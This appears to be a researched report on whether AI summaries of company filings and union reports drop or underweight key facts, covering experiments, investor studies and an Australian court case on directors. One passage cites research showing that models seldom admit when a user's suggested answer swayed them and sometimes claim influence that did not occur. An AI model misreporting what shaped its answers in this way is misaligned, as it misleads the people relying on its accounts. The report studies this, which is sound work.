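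The ranking also changed when the researchers had Gemini use five labels instead of three. The context prompt then did best on MD&A sections, where 18.7% of judgements flipped, compared with 21.3% for checking and 36.0% for the plain prompt. On calls, 30.7% flipped with both the context prompt and the plain prompt, while checking reduced the rate to 23.3%. The context prompt therefore looks like a sensible default for written reports, while checking may be worth adding for transcripts. Summarising and checking all 300 MD&A sections cost only about $9, or 3 cents each, compared with just over 2 cents each for a plain summary.

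None of these methods came close to the 7.0% rate for rereading. Checking can also miss omissions, because the agent investigates only where the two summaries differ. If both models leave out the union's legal claim, the agent won't investigate it. This could happen often, as there are signs that models tend to omit the same things.

### Small models and no human readers

Lee and colleagues name only small, cheap models, and much stronger ones were available by December 2026. A stronger summariser would probably keep more context. The effect of a stronger judge is harder to predict. It might detect that a summary lacked an important comparison and give a less confident judgement. But it might also make better use of the full text, and so lose more when it had only the summary.

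The researchers acknowledge that no people took part in the study. A person who reads that income rose 4% may wonder why and look it up, but the judges in the study could not ask questions. The full text is also a demanding standard for comparison, because many members would never read a whole MD&A section. Without a summary, they would skim the section, read a news story or read nothing. A summary that reverses a careful reader's judgement in a fifth of cases may still be better than any of these.

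A flip shows that the summary led to a different judgement, but the judgement from the full text could have been the wrong one. The only test against real share returns used a commercial forecasting product, which Lee and colleagues do not name. They measured how well its ranking of companies by predicted return matched the ranking by actual return over the next quarter. The match was 8.3% better with checked summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% better than with plain summaries. This implies that the match was about 12.5% worse with plain summaries than with the full documents.

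These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers withheld the underlying scores as commercially confidential. If the forecasts were very weak to begin with, they would still be very weak after an 8.3% improvement. The result fits the idea that a good summary can help by removing distractions, but outsiders can't check it.

The evidence also covers only very large US companies, whose filings are longer and more heavily vetted by lawyers than a charity's annual report. The judges were asked a narrow question, so a summary that dropped a chief executive's pay rise would probably cause no flip. Researchers could adapt the method by asking the judge whether to re-elect a director or approve a pay report. They would need annual reports and pay reports, since a quarterly MD&A doesn't normally contain the information for either vote.

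Some of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. LinqAlpha sells an AI platform for investment research and says more than 70 financial institutions use it. LG AI Research runs a service that scores about 8,000 Korean and US shares every day, and LSEG markets a similar product, built with LG's technology, in its *AI powered equity forecast score fact sheet*. Such companies benefit if investors believe that ordinary summaries are unreliable and specialist systems are safer. But Lee and colleagues published their prompts in full, and their own figures show that anyone can get most of the improvement on filings by pasting the context prompt into an ordinary chatbot.

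## Whether a risk disclosure in a long filing affects the machine's judgement

Lee and colleagues' flip test assumes that a model given the full text takes the important facts into account. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested this by adding a serious risk to a company's filing and measuring how much more likely the model became to recommend selling the shares. In long documents the risk often made almost no difference, even though the model could describe it correctly when asked. The researchers, from Boston College and Columbia Business School, call their August paper a "very preliminary draft", so the figures may change.

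### One paragraph and a lot of padding

Liu and Liu wrote one risk paragraph for each of twelve US companies' annual reports. Typical subjects were a lawsuit settlement or a loan covenant (a condition set by a lender) that the company was close to breaching. Each paragraph gave specific amounts, and the researchers discarded any that would have required a change elsewhere in the report, such as to a subtotal. They also wrote five harmless paragraphs of equal length to go in the same place.

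The model read a condensed filing and had to answer buy, hold or sell. With open models, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly, which gives a precise measure:

Influence = sell probability with the risk paragraph − average sell probability with the five replacements

Suppose the sell probability is 30% with the risk paragraph, and 26%, 27%, 26%, 28% and 27% with the replacements. The replacements average 26.8%, so the influence is 3.2 percentage points.

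Liu and Liu then padded the document from 2,000 tokens to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. Unlike the rest of the 10-K, which may contain good reasons to worry less about the risk, this padding adds no facts about the company, so a careful reader should give the risk the same weight at every length. The longest version has about 96,000 words, well short of an average FTSE 100 report.

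Adding any paragraph can slightly change a model's answer. To measure this noise, the researchers also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company and checked whether the real risk disclosure changed the answer more than they did.

### Found but not used

These are the average influences, in percentage points, with the padding placed before the company's own material:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
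|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| gemma-4-12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Most of the detailed work used the model in the top row, a small one not yet trained as a chatbot. Its response became indistinguishable from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. At 8,000, the response was still just detectable if the padding came after the company's material, but not if the padding came before.

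In separate tests, Liu and Liu asked the same model what the filing said about the matter and checked the amounts in its answer. The amounts were right for all twelve companies at every filing length, and the model never reported the risk when the filing lacked it. But the question named the matter, so the test doesn't show that the model would have mentioned the risk unprompted.

A shift of 3.2 points would seldom change the recommendation that a user sees. The more worrying result comes from seven versions of each risk, ranging from nearly harmless to nearly in default. The sell probability was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest at 2,000 tokens, but only 4 points higher at 128,000. At the longer length, the model still usually rated the worse of two versions as worse (79% of the time, down from 93%), but it rated a company close to default as only slightly less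 attractive than a sound one.

The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain this. When Liu and Liu asked about the chance of a credit-rating downgrade instead, the influence still fell, from between 4 and 5 points at 2,000 tokens to less than 1 at 128,000.

### Stronger and weaker models

The 27B model responded about as strongly at 128,000 tokens as the 9B model did at 2,000. That was only a third as strong as the 27B model's own response to the short document.

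Because the commercial model qwen3.8-max doesn't provide its probabilities, the researchers asked it to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year. The risk paragraph raised its estimate by 6.1 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.2 points at 128,000. Liu and Liu conclude that greater capability delays the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence from this model is weak, because the decline was not statistically significant and the gap between its estimates for the mildest and worst risks was still 88% as large.

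Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two judges in Lee and colleagues' study, did much worse. The risk made it 16.5 points more likely to recommend selling when the filing was 2,000 tokens long, but only 2.9 points more likely at 128,000 tokens. At that length, it could give the details of the risk for only seven of the twelve companies. Some of the flips Lee and colleagues counted may therefore have occurred because the judge underused facts in the full text. Their documents were probably far shorter than 128,000 tokens, so the problem would have been milder.

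In documents of 8,000 tokens or more, the risk made the chatbot version of the 9B model 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend selling when the padding came first. When the padding came last, the risk made it slightly more likely to do so at some of the same lengths. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this, which matters because members use chatbots, not base models.

They tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) did test such models, but with invented scenarios instead of filings. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records to see whether the model changed which account it supported.

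| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

In another part of the study, the newer GPT model made less use of one kind of evidence than the older one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether two reports came from independent evidence (70 points), while GPT-6 Sol barely responded (under 1 point). A member therefore can't assume that a strong new model will give proper weight to everything it finds.

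Strong models also do worse on longer documents. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models on documents of up to a million tokens, found that most got gradually worse as length increased to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 then lost another 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, a range that includes the average FTSE 100 report. But these scores measure how well a model completes tasks, not how much one fact influences its judgement.

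### Twenty real filings

Liu and Liu also tested disclosures that companies had written themselves. They chose twenty 10-Ks filed after the models' training ended, each with a self-contained disclosure such as a settlement or heavy dependence on one customer. They replaced the disclosure with neutral text and compared the model's judgements of the two versions. They deleted any other passage that repeated the same amounts, so the model couldn't find the fact elsewhere.

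In extracts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the 27B model's sell probability by 3.7 points, although the margin of error just included zero. The sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news raised it by 4.2 points, which was statistically significant. In the complete filings, the average effect was zero, give or take 0.3 points, yet the model answered questions about all twenty disclosures correctly.

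Some of that drop could be reasonable, because a complete filing may show, for example, that the company has plenty of cash to pay a settlement. But such reassuring facts are unlikely to explain the drop for nearly all twenty companies. A bigger weakness is that the result comes from one model. The 9B model didn't respond to the real disclosures even in short extracts.

### How the risk gets lost

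The researchers looked inside the 9B model to trace what happened to information about the risk. At the paragraph disclosing the risk, the model's internal representation of it was about as strong in a long document as in a short one. From there, the information can reach the final judgement by two routes. One is attention, a mechanism that lets the model look back at the original words. The other is a running summary of everything so far, which some of the model's layers keep. That summary has a fixed size, so a longer document leaves less room for each fact.

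To test the running summary, Liu and Liu processed two documents that differed only in the risk paragraph, and swapped their running summaries partway through. When the risky document received the harmless document's summary, about two-thirds of the risk's influence disappeared, even though the model could still look back at the paragraph. With the reverse swap, 44% of the influence appeared in the harmless document, which didn't mention the risk. Preventing the model from looking back at the paragraph removed 44–48% of the influence. Both the running summary and looking back therefore matter in this model, but these tests used short documents. An overcrowded running summary is a plausible explanation for the results in long documents, though the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested it directly.

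The length of the document mattered more than the position of the risk disclosure. In a 32,000-token document, the risk paragraph's effect on the model's judgement was indistinguishable from noise whether the paragraph was 1,000 or 24,000 tokens before the question. With this model, a company that wanted to hide a risk would gain more by lengthening its filing than by reordering it.

Earlier work also suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded 1,000 multiple-choice questions with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. Some models got worse even when the padding was blank space.

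### Notes that leave the risk out

Chunk-and-summarise did not solve the problem in Liu and Liu's test, even though each chunk was short. The 9B model took notes on each chunk and then judged the company from the notes alone. The risk had no influence on its judgement at any length they tested, including 2,000 tokens, where the whole document fitted into one chunk and the model was judging from its own summary.

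This happened because the notes usually left out the risk, so the model made its judgement without receiving that information. At 2,000 tokens, the risk was missing from all 24 sets of notes (two layouts for each of the twelve companies), and at 128,000 it was missing from 21. The model typically copied revenue, expenses and cash from the top of each chunk until it reached its length limit, often mid-sentence. When the researchers inserted the risk paragraphs into the twelve companies' complete 10-Ks, none of the notes kept the facts.

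This failure depended on a tight limit and a general instruction, and a better design might avoid it. In *Gavel* (2026), which tested summaries of long legal cases, the five best models did worst on rare items such as settlements, which tend to appear near the end of the documents. A method that worked through the cases chunk by chunk with a checklist found more. The failure seems to come from asking for general notes, not from splitting the document.

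AI agents have a similar problem when they replace a long working history with a summary to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, these summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A caveat in an annual report can be lost in much the same way, because it is rarely the main point.

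### A restatement next to the question

The method that worked best had two steps. The model first answered a specific question about what the filing said on the matter, including the amounts and current status. The researchers then placed that answer immediately before the investment question and left the full filing available. These are the results for the 9B model, in percentage points of influence:

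| Method | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Judging from notes on each chunk | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reading the whole document once | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Exact copy of the paragraph before the question | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Structured restatement before the question | 12.6 | 8.5 |

At 128,000 tokens, the restatement had an effect in the expected direction for all twelve companies, though the average effect was smaller (5.5 points) when the padding came after the company's material. In the twelve complete 10-Ks, the restatement raised the disclosure's influence from about zero to 4.3 points. A restatement written by the researchers worked as well as the model's own, so a pension adviser or shareholder group could in principle supply one.

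An exact copy did surprisingly little, even though it put the same facts in the same place as the restatement. At 2,000 tokens the copy removed nearly all of the paragraph's influence, and Liu and Liu don't explain why. Repeating the paragraph four times within the document helped a little, but at 128,000 tokens it still had less than a third of the influence that one mention had at 2,000. The restatement was shorter, better organised and focused on a specific question, but the experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most.

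Extra reasoning didn't help either. When the researchers turned on qwen3.8-max's reasoning mode, the risk's effect on its default estimate at 2,000 tokens fell from 6.1 points to about 2. At 128,000 tokens, the effect fell from 3.1 points to 2.2 with low reasoning effort and 0.2 with the highest. The test covered only one company's model, and careful reasoning may have led it to rate the risk as small. In *ATLAS*, reasoning models scored higher than others at every length, so reasoning may help a model complete a task without increasing the weight it gives a particular risk.

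### What a correct answer tells a member

Suppose a member of the invented trade union uploads its full report and asks, "Does the report mention any legal claims?" The chatbot correctly describes the claim that the auditor highlighted. In a new conversation, the member asks whether the union is in good financial health, and the chatbot answers yes. The first answer shows that the chatbot could find the claim when asked about it, but not that the claim affected the second answer.

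The member would probably do better to ask both questions in the same conversation, starting with the specific one. The chatbot's description of the claim would then come just before the request for a verdict, much like the restatement in the experiment. Liu and Liu didn't test ordinary conversations, however, and the approach only works for risks the member thinks to ask about.

A chatbot's answer when asked whether a risk disclosure affected its judgement would be weak evidence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models quiz questions along with an answer suggested by the user, then removed the suggestion to see whether the model's answer changed. When the suggestion had made the difference, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71%, but also said it had used the suggestion in 65% of the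 cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

A more reliable check is to delete the paragraph and ask the chatbot for its verdict again. But its answers vary from one run to the next, and a member who sees only "buy" or "sell" would need thousands of repeats to detect an effect of three points, so this check is a job for regulators or the companies that sell these tools.

### The right size or an overreaction

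The restatement more than offset the effect of length. With it, the risk had over two and a half times as much influence at 128,000 tokens as it had at 2,000 tokens without it. Even at 2,000 tokens, the restatement roughly quadrupled the risk's influence. Liu and Liu accept that restating a risk makes it more prominent at any length. They put more weight on the share of influence that remained after padding, which was 67% with the restatement and 12% without it.

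The researchers' only benchmark for the size of the effect is the 23-point gap between the mildest and worst risks. The original 3.2 points is about 14% of that gap, while 8.5 points is 37% and 12.6 points is 55%. It looks excessive for one paragraph about a tight covenant to move the judgement more than half the distance from nearly harmless to nearly in default. But the 23-point gap came from documents without a restatement, and adding one might have widened it too. The researchers could test this by restating all seven versions of each risk. If restating the mild versions raised the sell probability almost as much as restating the severe ones, the machine would be reacting mostly to the restatement itself, not to the severity of the risk.

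Part of the increase may also come from a lowered baseline. When the filing contained only a harmless paragraph, the model presumably answered that it had found no such risk, and that answer could have lowered the sell probability.

Other research suggests that a model may overreact to a risk disclosure. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), five models chose between products using fixed requirements, after reading reviews of features unrelated to those requirements. Praise for the wrong product made the models 19 points more likely to choose it, and even criticism made them 17 points more likely to do so. Simply drawing attention to something can give it too much weight. Restating a risk could therefore make the verdict too gloomy, especially if the member has asked only about risks and not about insurance or cash reserves that might cover them.

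Instructions on weighing the evidence can have an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues found that, for Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts raised the effect of swapping the two sources' records from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. They warn that relying more on a piece of evidence doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

The original 3.2 points may not be right either. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that the typical price change forecast by GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 was less than 40% as large as the actual one. That could mean models react too weakly to what they read, though small forecasts are also sensible when the future is very uncertain.

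Liu and Liu can't settle the question because they invented the risks in their main experiments, so there are no later outcomes to check. The default estimates would be the easiest to test. Researchers could find real companies that disclosed tight covenants, compare their one-year default rate with that of similar companies, and check whether the difference was closer to the model's response with a restatement or without one.

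## What investors do when they are given a machine summary

The readers in Lee and colleagues' flip test and in Liu and Liu's risk experiments were all language models. Wong, Yi, Yu and colleagues (April 2025) offered machine summaries to people in a field experiment at the online meetings that 1,105 Chinese companies held with investors in 2023. They counted the questions investors asked, because questions let shareholders with too few shares to outvote a board press it in public on matters such as a fall in profits.

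### Summaries at 1,105 company meetings

At some of the meetings, investors could click on a machine summary that made five points about the company. At others, the summary also labelled its points by sentiment, as good or bad news. A control group of companies held meetings without a summary. This group is essential because a company with poor results will attract questions even without a summary.

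Five points is very few. Even for the invented trade union's report, which had six facts, the machine would have to combine two or drop one. The labels are another judgement the machine can get wrong. It might well mark the union's 4% rise in income as good news, despite the building sale.

Investors asked many more questions when a summary was on offer:

| | No summary | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 14.27 | 19.86 |
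| Share on topics in the summary | 50% | 57% |
| Questions on those topics (approximate) | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Questions on other topics (approximate) | 7.1 | 8.5 |

The two averages differ by 39%, while Wong and colleagues put the effect at 46%. Both figures are large, and they needn't match. The 39% compares raw averages, which a few very busy meetings can shift substantially. An estimate like the 46% normally comes from a statistical model that estimates proportional differences and adjusts for differences between companies, such as their size.

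The five to six extra questions per meeting are also a little surprising, because on average only about a tenth of the participants clicked on the summary. If a typical meeting had 100 participants, only ten would have opened it. If it had 500, 50 would have, which makes the increase easier to believe. The offer of a summary may also have reminded people that they could ask something, or one reader's question may have prompted others. So the experiment is good evidence of what happens when a meeting offers a summary, but weaker evidence of how reading one affects a person.

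The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of questions by the share on each kind of topic. By these estimates, questions on the summary's topics rose by more than half, while questions on everything else rose by about a fifth. The summaries shifted attention towards the topics they covered, but they don't seem to have reduced the number of questions about other topics.

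Investors took up the negative points more than the positive ones. This suggests that people who see bad news will ask about it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that summaries will help members hold leaders to account. It also makes leaving out bad news more harmful. If a summary of the union's report omits the legal claim, the members lose a question that several of them might have asked, whereas omitting the new training centre probably loses the general secretary one friendly question.

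Experienced investors moved the other way, towards topics outside the summary. Perhaps they already knew the five points or assumed that someone else would raise them. The overall share still shifted towards the summary's topics, so less experienced investors must have followed the summary quite closely. At an open meeting the two groups can help each other because everyone hears the answers, but a member who reads a summary alone at home doesn't get that help from a more experienced member.

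The participants had already chosen to attend a company meeting, which most shareholders never do. The experiment also took place in 2023, so the models that wrote the summaries are several generations old. Asking questions is also only a first step toward holding managers to account. A manager can answer with a platitude, and five extra questions at a meeting may not change any votes.

### When the alternative is reading nothing

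The usual defence of a partial summary is that most members would otherwise read nothing. At 250 words a minute, an average FTSE 100 report takes about ten hours to read, and a small shareholder's vote will almost never decide the result. Five accurate points are clearly better than knowing nothing about the year. The Chinese experiment supports this defence, since investors seem to have asked slightly more about the omitted topics too.

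The objection is that a summary steers people away from whatever it omits. There is some evidence for this outside company meetings. *How do retail investors respond to summary disclosure?* (Darendeli, 2025) found that private investors in mutual funds reacted more to the performance figures in a fund's factsheet when the research firm Morningstar distributed it and so made those figures prominent. The result comes from real trades, so it is more persuasive than a survey. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries in online shopping, cites research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow. It also cites a study of social media in which AI summaries made readers think that polarised discussions were balanced. A summary of a bitter union conference could have the same effect on members who weren't there.

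Whether the defence or the objection is right depends on what each member would have done without the summary. Suppose the invented union has 1,000 members, and 40 of them would normally read the report and learn of the general secretary's 9% pay rise. The union circulates a machine summary that omits pay. Three hundred members read it, including 30 of those 40, who then skip the report. Far more members learn that income rose 4%, but only 10 learn of the pay rise.

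That matters because a few careful readers can protect the other members by asking an awkward question at the conference or writing to the other branches. A summary that reaches hundreds of new readers could still weaken scrutiny if it leads those few to stop reading the full report. The experienced Chinese investors' response is reassuring, since the summary prompted them to look for information elsewhere. But they were at a meeting where managers were waiting for questions, and opening a long report at home takes much more effort.

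A partial summary can also leave a member worse off than no summary. A member who has read nothing usually knows it and may abstain or ask a better-informed colleague how to vote, while one who has read that income rose 4% may vote for the leadership because of it. Covering more of the report would help, but a short list of what the summary leaves out might help nearly as much, because the member would know that they hadn't yet read about pay or the auditor's report.

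One more measurement would do much to settle the argument. Companies and unions can usually count how often people download their reports. If they offered a machine summary to a random half of their members, they could see whether that half opened the full report less often than the rest, and whether any drop came from people who had opened it in earlier years.

### How many investors use AI to read filings

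The argument also depends on how many members use machine summaries, and surveys differ even on how many investors use AI at all. Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite an Opinium survey of 836 UK retail investors, in which 54% had used AI to get investment-related information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. The 54% is more than double the 23% in Fidelity's UK survey, but Fidelity asked more narrowly about using AI to inform investment decisions. A person can look up a share price with AI without basing a decision on it.

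In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) reports that 47% of the retail investors he and two colleagues surveyed had used generative AI to process financial information or inform a decision, and that 28% did so at least once a week. The most common purpose was to make sense of financial information. But the researchers recruited people through a popular brokerage platform and Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, so they probably reached investors who are unusually comfortable with new software.

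*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.7 million Chinese queries from the first half of 2024 and found that users rarely asked for summaries of filings. The queries record what people typed, which is better evidence than what they remember doing. The number of queries rose around company announcements. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that some users may not know what the software can do, or may struggle to write a request that produces the summary they want.

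Habits may have changed a lot since then, as chatbots have become better at handling long documents. But if a company, union or pension scheme attached a machine summary to its report, the summary would probably reach many people who would never have requested one. The organisation would then choose the prompt, and members could not easily find out what it was.

### Confidence after using a chatbot

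Chatbot answers can lead investors to overestimate their own ability, even when the answers are accurate and complete. Croom tested this in three experiments with a fictional assistant called FinGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5. In the first, 264 accounting students read earnings releases from two invented sportswear companies and had five minutes per company to answer five questions. One group typed questions to FinGPT and watched its answers appear word by word. Another saw the same questions and answers as a block of text, much like an ordinary summary. A third group had no AI.

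Afterwards, Croom asked the students to imagine another company's annual report and rate how well they could answer detailed questions about it without help. They also took a ten-question quiz on the two companies:

| | No AI | Static AI text | AI chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability (1 to 11) | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.69 |
| Quiz score (out of 10) | 4.62 | 6.65 | 6.05 |

AI help clearly improved understanding. Students who read the static text got two more questions right than those who had no AI, and rated their own ability about the same. Students who used the chat learned less than those who read the static text, but rated their own ability higher. Croom argues that chatting back and forth makes people feel in control, so they take some credit for the machine's work. They may also remember how they got an answer better than they remember the answer.

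The quiz results are stronger than the results on confidence. Chat users rated their own ability half a point higher on an 11-point scale than readers of static text did, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. In the second experiment, 120 students all typed their own questions, but half used a clumsier FinGPT that took 30 seconds to respond and mixed in answers to other questions. Those with the smoother version again rated themselves about half a point higher, but this difference just missed significance even on a one-sided test. Finding a similar difference in both experiments is more convincing than finding it in one, though neither result is strong on its own.

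The third experiment is closer to what a real shareholder does. Croom recruited 389 people with experience of investing in shares and asked them to use FinGPT to decide whether to invest in one company. Some had to look up simple facts, such as sales in North America. Others had to interpret the facts, such as which regions had contributed most and what that indicated. Among those who had to interpret facts, people who used the chat felt better able to evaluate the investment than people who read the static text (8.48 against 7.89 out of 11). The chat made no significant difference for those who only looked up facts. This makes sense if people take credit only for work they doubt they could have done alone.

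Croom concludes that the chat also made people more willing to invest, but the evidence is thin. He predicted that the effect would be larger with the harder questions, and found no sign of that. His conclusion rests on an indirect calculation, in which the chat raised people's opinion of their ability and people with a higher opinion of it were more willing to invest. But he asked about willingness to invest before ability, so people who had just called a share attractive may have rated their ability highly to match.

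These experiments tested how well people understood an earnings release, not whether they made better or worse investments. Croom also made sure that FinGPT gave everyone the relevant information, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot leaves out the auditor's warning. If a summary did omit the warning, a member who overestimated their own ability would presumably be less likely to go back to the report and find it.

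Careful members face a difficulty, because FutureSearch's analyst got more useful facts by asking a series of narrow questions, but having a conversation like that also raised people's confidence. The extra facts are probably worth it. In Croom's first experiment, even the chat users did much better on the quiz than students without AI, and half a point of undeserved confidence is a fairly small drawback. Croom suggests that developers could include references to sources in the chatbot's answers, which might remind users who did the work. Members who follow those references would also see what appears next to the quoted figure.

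### Plain English and the urge to invest

In Croom's experiment, a static summary did not inflate confidence, but a summary's wording can still affect what people want to do. *How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Zihan Gong and Sebastian Müller of the Technical University of Munich. They collected 60 summary prospectuses, the documents that US investment funds must give to buyers. These are already supposed to be plain-English versions of a longer legal document, but they averaged thousands of words and were full of terms such as "leverage" and "beta".

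Gong and Müller had GPT-4 cut each prospectus to 300 words in two ways. Their first experiment, with 305 retail investors in May 2024, tested one version for readers with no financial background and another for experienced investors. They worried that they had made the harder version artificially difficult, so in the second experiment, with 314 people in December 2025, they compared the easy version with one of the same length and structure that kept the prospectus's professional terms.

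In that second experiment, readers rated the easy versions about 11% more accessible and were 10% more likely to say they would invest. These effects were just as large for readers who scored high on a ten-question test of financial knowledge as for those who scored low.

Readers rated how understandable the text seemed to them, which doesn't show that they could have stated the fund's annual fee or its main risk. GPT-4 may have left out the fee and the risk when it cut thousands of words to 300. A summary without them would be very easy to read and would make the fund look like a good investment, so readers may have become keener on the funds without understanding them better. To rule this out, someone would need to list the fees and risks in the 60 prospectuses, count how many each version kept, and test readers on them.

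Both versions were machine summaries, so the experiments show the effect of plain wording, not of replacing a prospectus with a summary. The closest evidence on the effect of that replacement comes from shopping. In the study by Alessa and colleagues, people said they would buy a product in 52.3% of cases after reading the original reviews and in 83.7% after reading positive machine summaries of them, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The effect is unlikely to be as large for annual reports, because a chatbot's summary of a filing is as likely to make a reader more negative about the company as more positive, and because voting differs from buying. But the study shows that a modest change of emphasis can strongly influence people who have no other information.

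A rise in willingness to invest can be good or bad. Many people keep too much of their savings in cash because investment documents frighten them, and a plain summary could help them. But a member judging the leaders needs a summary that raises support for the directors after a good year and lowers it after a bad one. If plain English raises support in both cases, it is advertising. Gong and Müller's experiments could test this quite easily by checking whether the easy version increased interest in expensive, risky funds as much as in cheap, safe ones.

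### What readers remember

Members often read a report weeks before they vote, so it also matters what they remember. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, gave people summaries of historical events and then tested their knowledge. Readers of AI summaries remembered more facts than readers of expert blog posts in one experiment and readers of Wikipedia articles in another, even when the AI summary had a political slant. So a member might remember a machine summary of the union's report well, including any slant, and a quiz on the facts would not reveal that slant.

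The advantage depends on the summary being right. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher quoted in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, describes an experiment in which people read articles and then got misleading AI summaries or chats about them. They retained less of the true information and were less confident about what they did remember.

A false summary can even override people's memory of what they saw. Sim, Eiger and Kohno showed people a short video of a car accident and, a day or two later, a summary of it (*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, 2026). When the researchers edited the summary to name the wrong road sign, 44.8% of readers correctly remembered which of two signs they had seen, compared with 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary. Knowing that an AI had written the summary made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries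 Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

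## The Star Entertainment judgment on directors and AI summaries

Unlike the people in those experiments, company directors take a legal risk if they read only a summary, because the law expects them to read the papers that managers send them before each board meeting. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* (FCA 196 of 2026), decided on 5 March, Australia's Federal Court considered how far AI could help with that reading. The case concerned Star Entertainment, a casino company whose senior managers had kept serious warnings from the board.

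*The Star Decision*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that AI played no part in the events. Justice Michael Lee's comments on AI are therefore general observations that did not affect who won, though other courts may find them persuasive.

### What went wrong at Star

Star dealt with junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. Its turnover from the largest of them, Suncity, grew from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). ASIC, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, is the company regulator that brought the case.

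People were swapping large amounts of cash for chips in Suncity's own gaming room, Salon 95. The chief executive, Matthias Bekier, received an email about this in May 2018. Paula Martin, the general counsel (the company's top lawyer) and company secretary, knew of an email to him that called the transactions a "grave concern", Lawyers Weekly reports. In June 2019 she also received a Hong Kong Jockey Club report stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises", but she did not tell the board.

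The other problem involved bank cards from China UnionPay, which banned their use for gambling. Star's customers gambled with them anyway, using National Australia Bank cash machines at the casino that let them withdraw up to A$500,000 a day. When the bank asked what customers were buying, Star mentioned hotels, restaurants and tourism but not gambling.

In December 2022 ASIC sued Bekier, Martin, two other executives and all seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the company. ASIC relied on section 180 of the Corporations Act, which requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The two other executives admitted breaches before the trial.

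### Where the warnings were

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account makes it possible to compare what managers knew with what they gave the board:

| The warning | What the board received |
|---|---|
| Chinese authorities had reportedly detained a junket operator, Mr Qin, in 2012 over alleged money laundering | The report of his detention, in an appendix to a paper in a 235-page pack. The paper itself did not point to it |
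| The accountancy firm KPMG found that Star had no documented assessment of the money-laundering risk from junkets | A summary that left this out, and word that managers had agreed to act on each recommendation |
| Suspicious cash dealings in Salon 95 | A lengthy paper with a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" |
| Details about Suncity and its chief executive, in a draft board paper | A paper from which Martin had removed them |

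The board also heard that Star was a "good, clean operation", according to an account of the judgment from the Australian site PLN.

A large language model could have helped the directors with only part of this. The detention was in the board pack, so a model asked specifically about money laundering would probably have found it, though one asked for a general summary might have missed it. No summary of the board papers could have included KPMG's findings, because managers had never put them in the papers.

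### Why the executives lost and the other directors won

Bekier argued that colleagues had repeatedly assured him that the company's controls were working. But he had information showing that the risks were higher than the board papers suggested. According to *When Management Fails the Board*, an analysis by the law firm Ashurst, the judge held that a reasonable person in his job would have noticed the gap and told the board. ASIC proved only part of its case against him.

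ASIC proved all of its case against Martin. She argued that she reported only to the chief executive and did not read emails she was merely copied on. The judge also rejected her claim that she only had to give the board information it had specifically requested.

The non-executives could rely on managers to raise serious problems unless they had reason to doubt them. An independent report in 2016 and a regulator's review in 2017 had been positive about Star's controls. ASIC focused on two board decisions to increase credit limits for long-standing junket customers, and the judge thought directors could reasonably concentrate on whether those customers would pay. ASIC's case was also awkward because it accused the executives of hiding the risks from the board and the board of failing to spot them.

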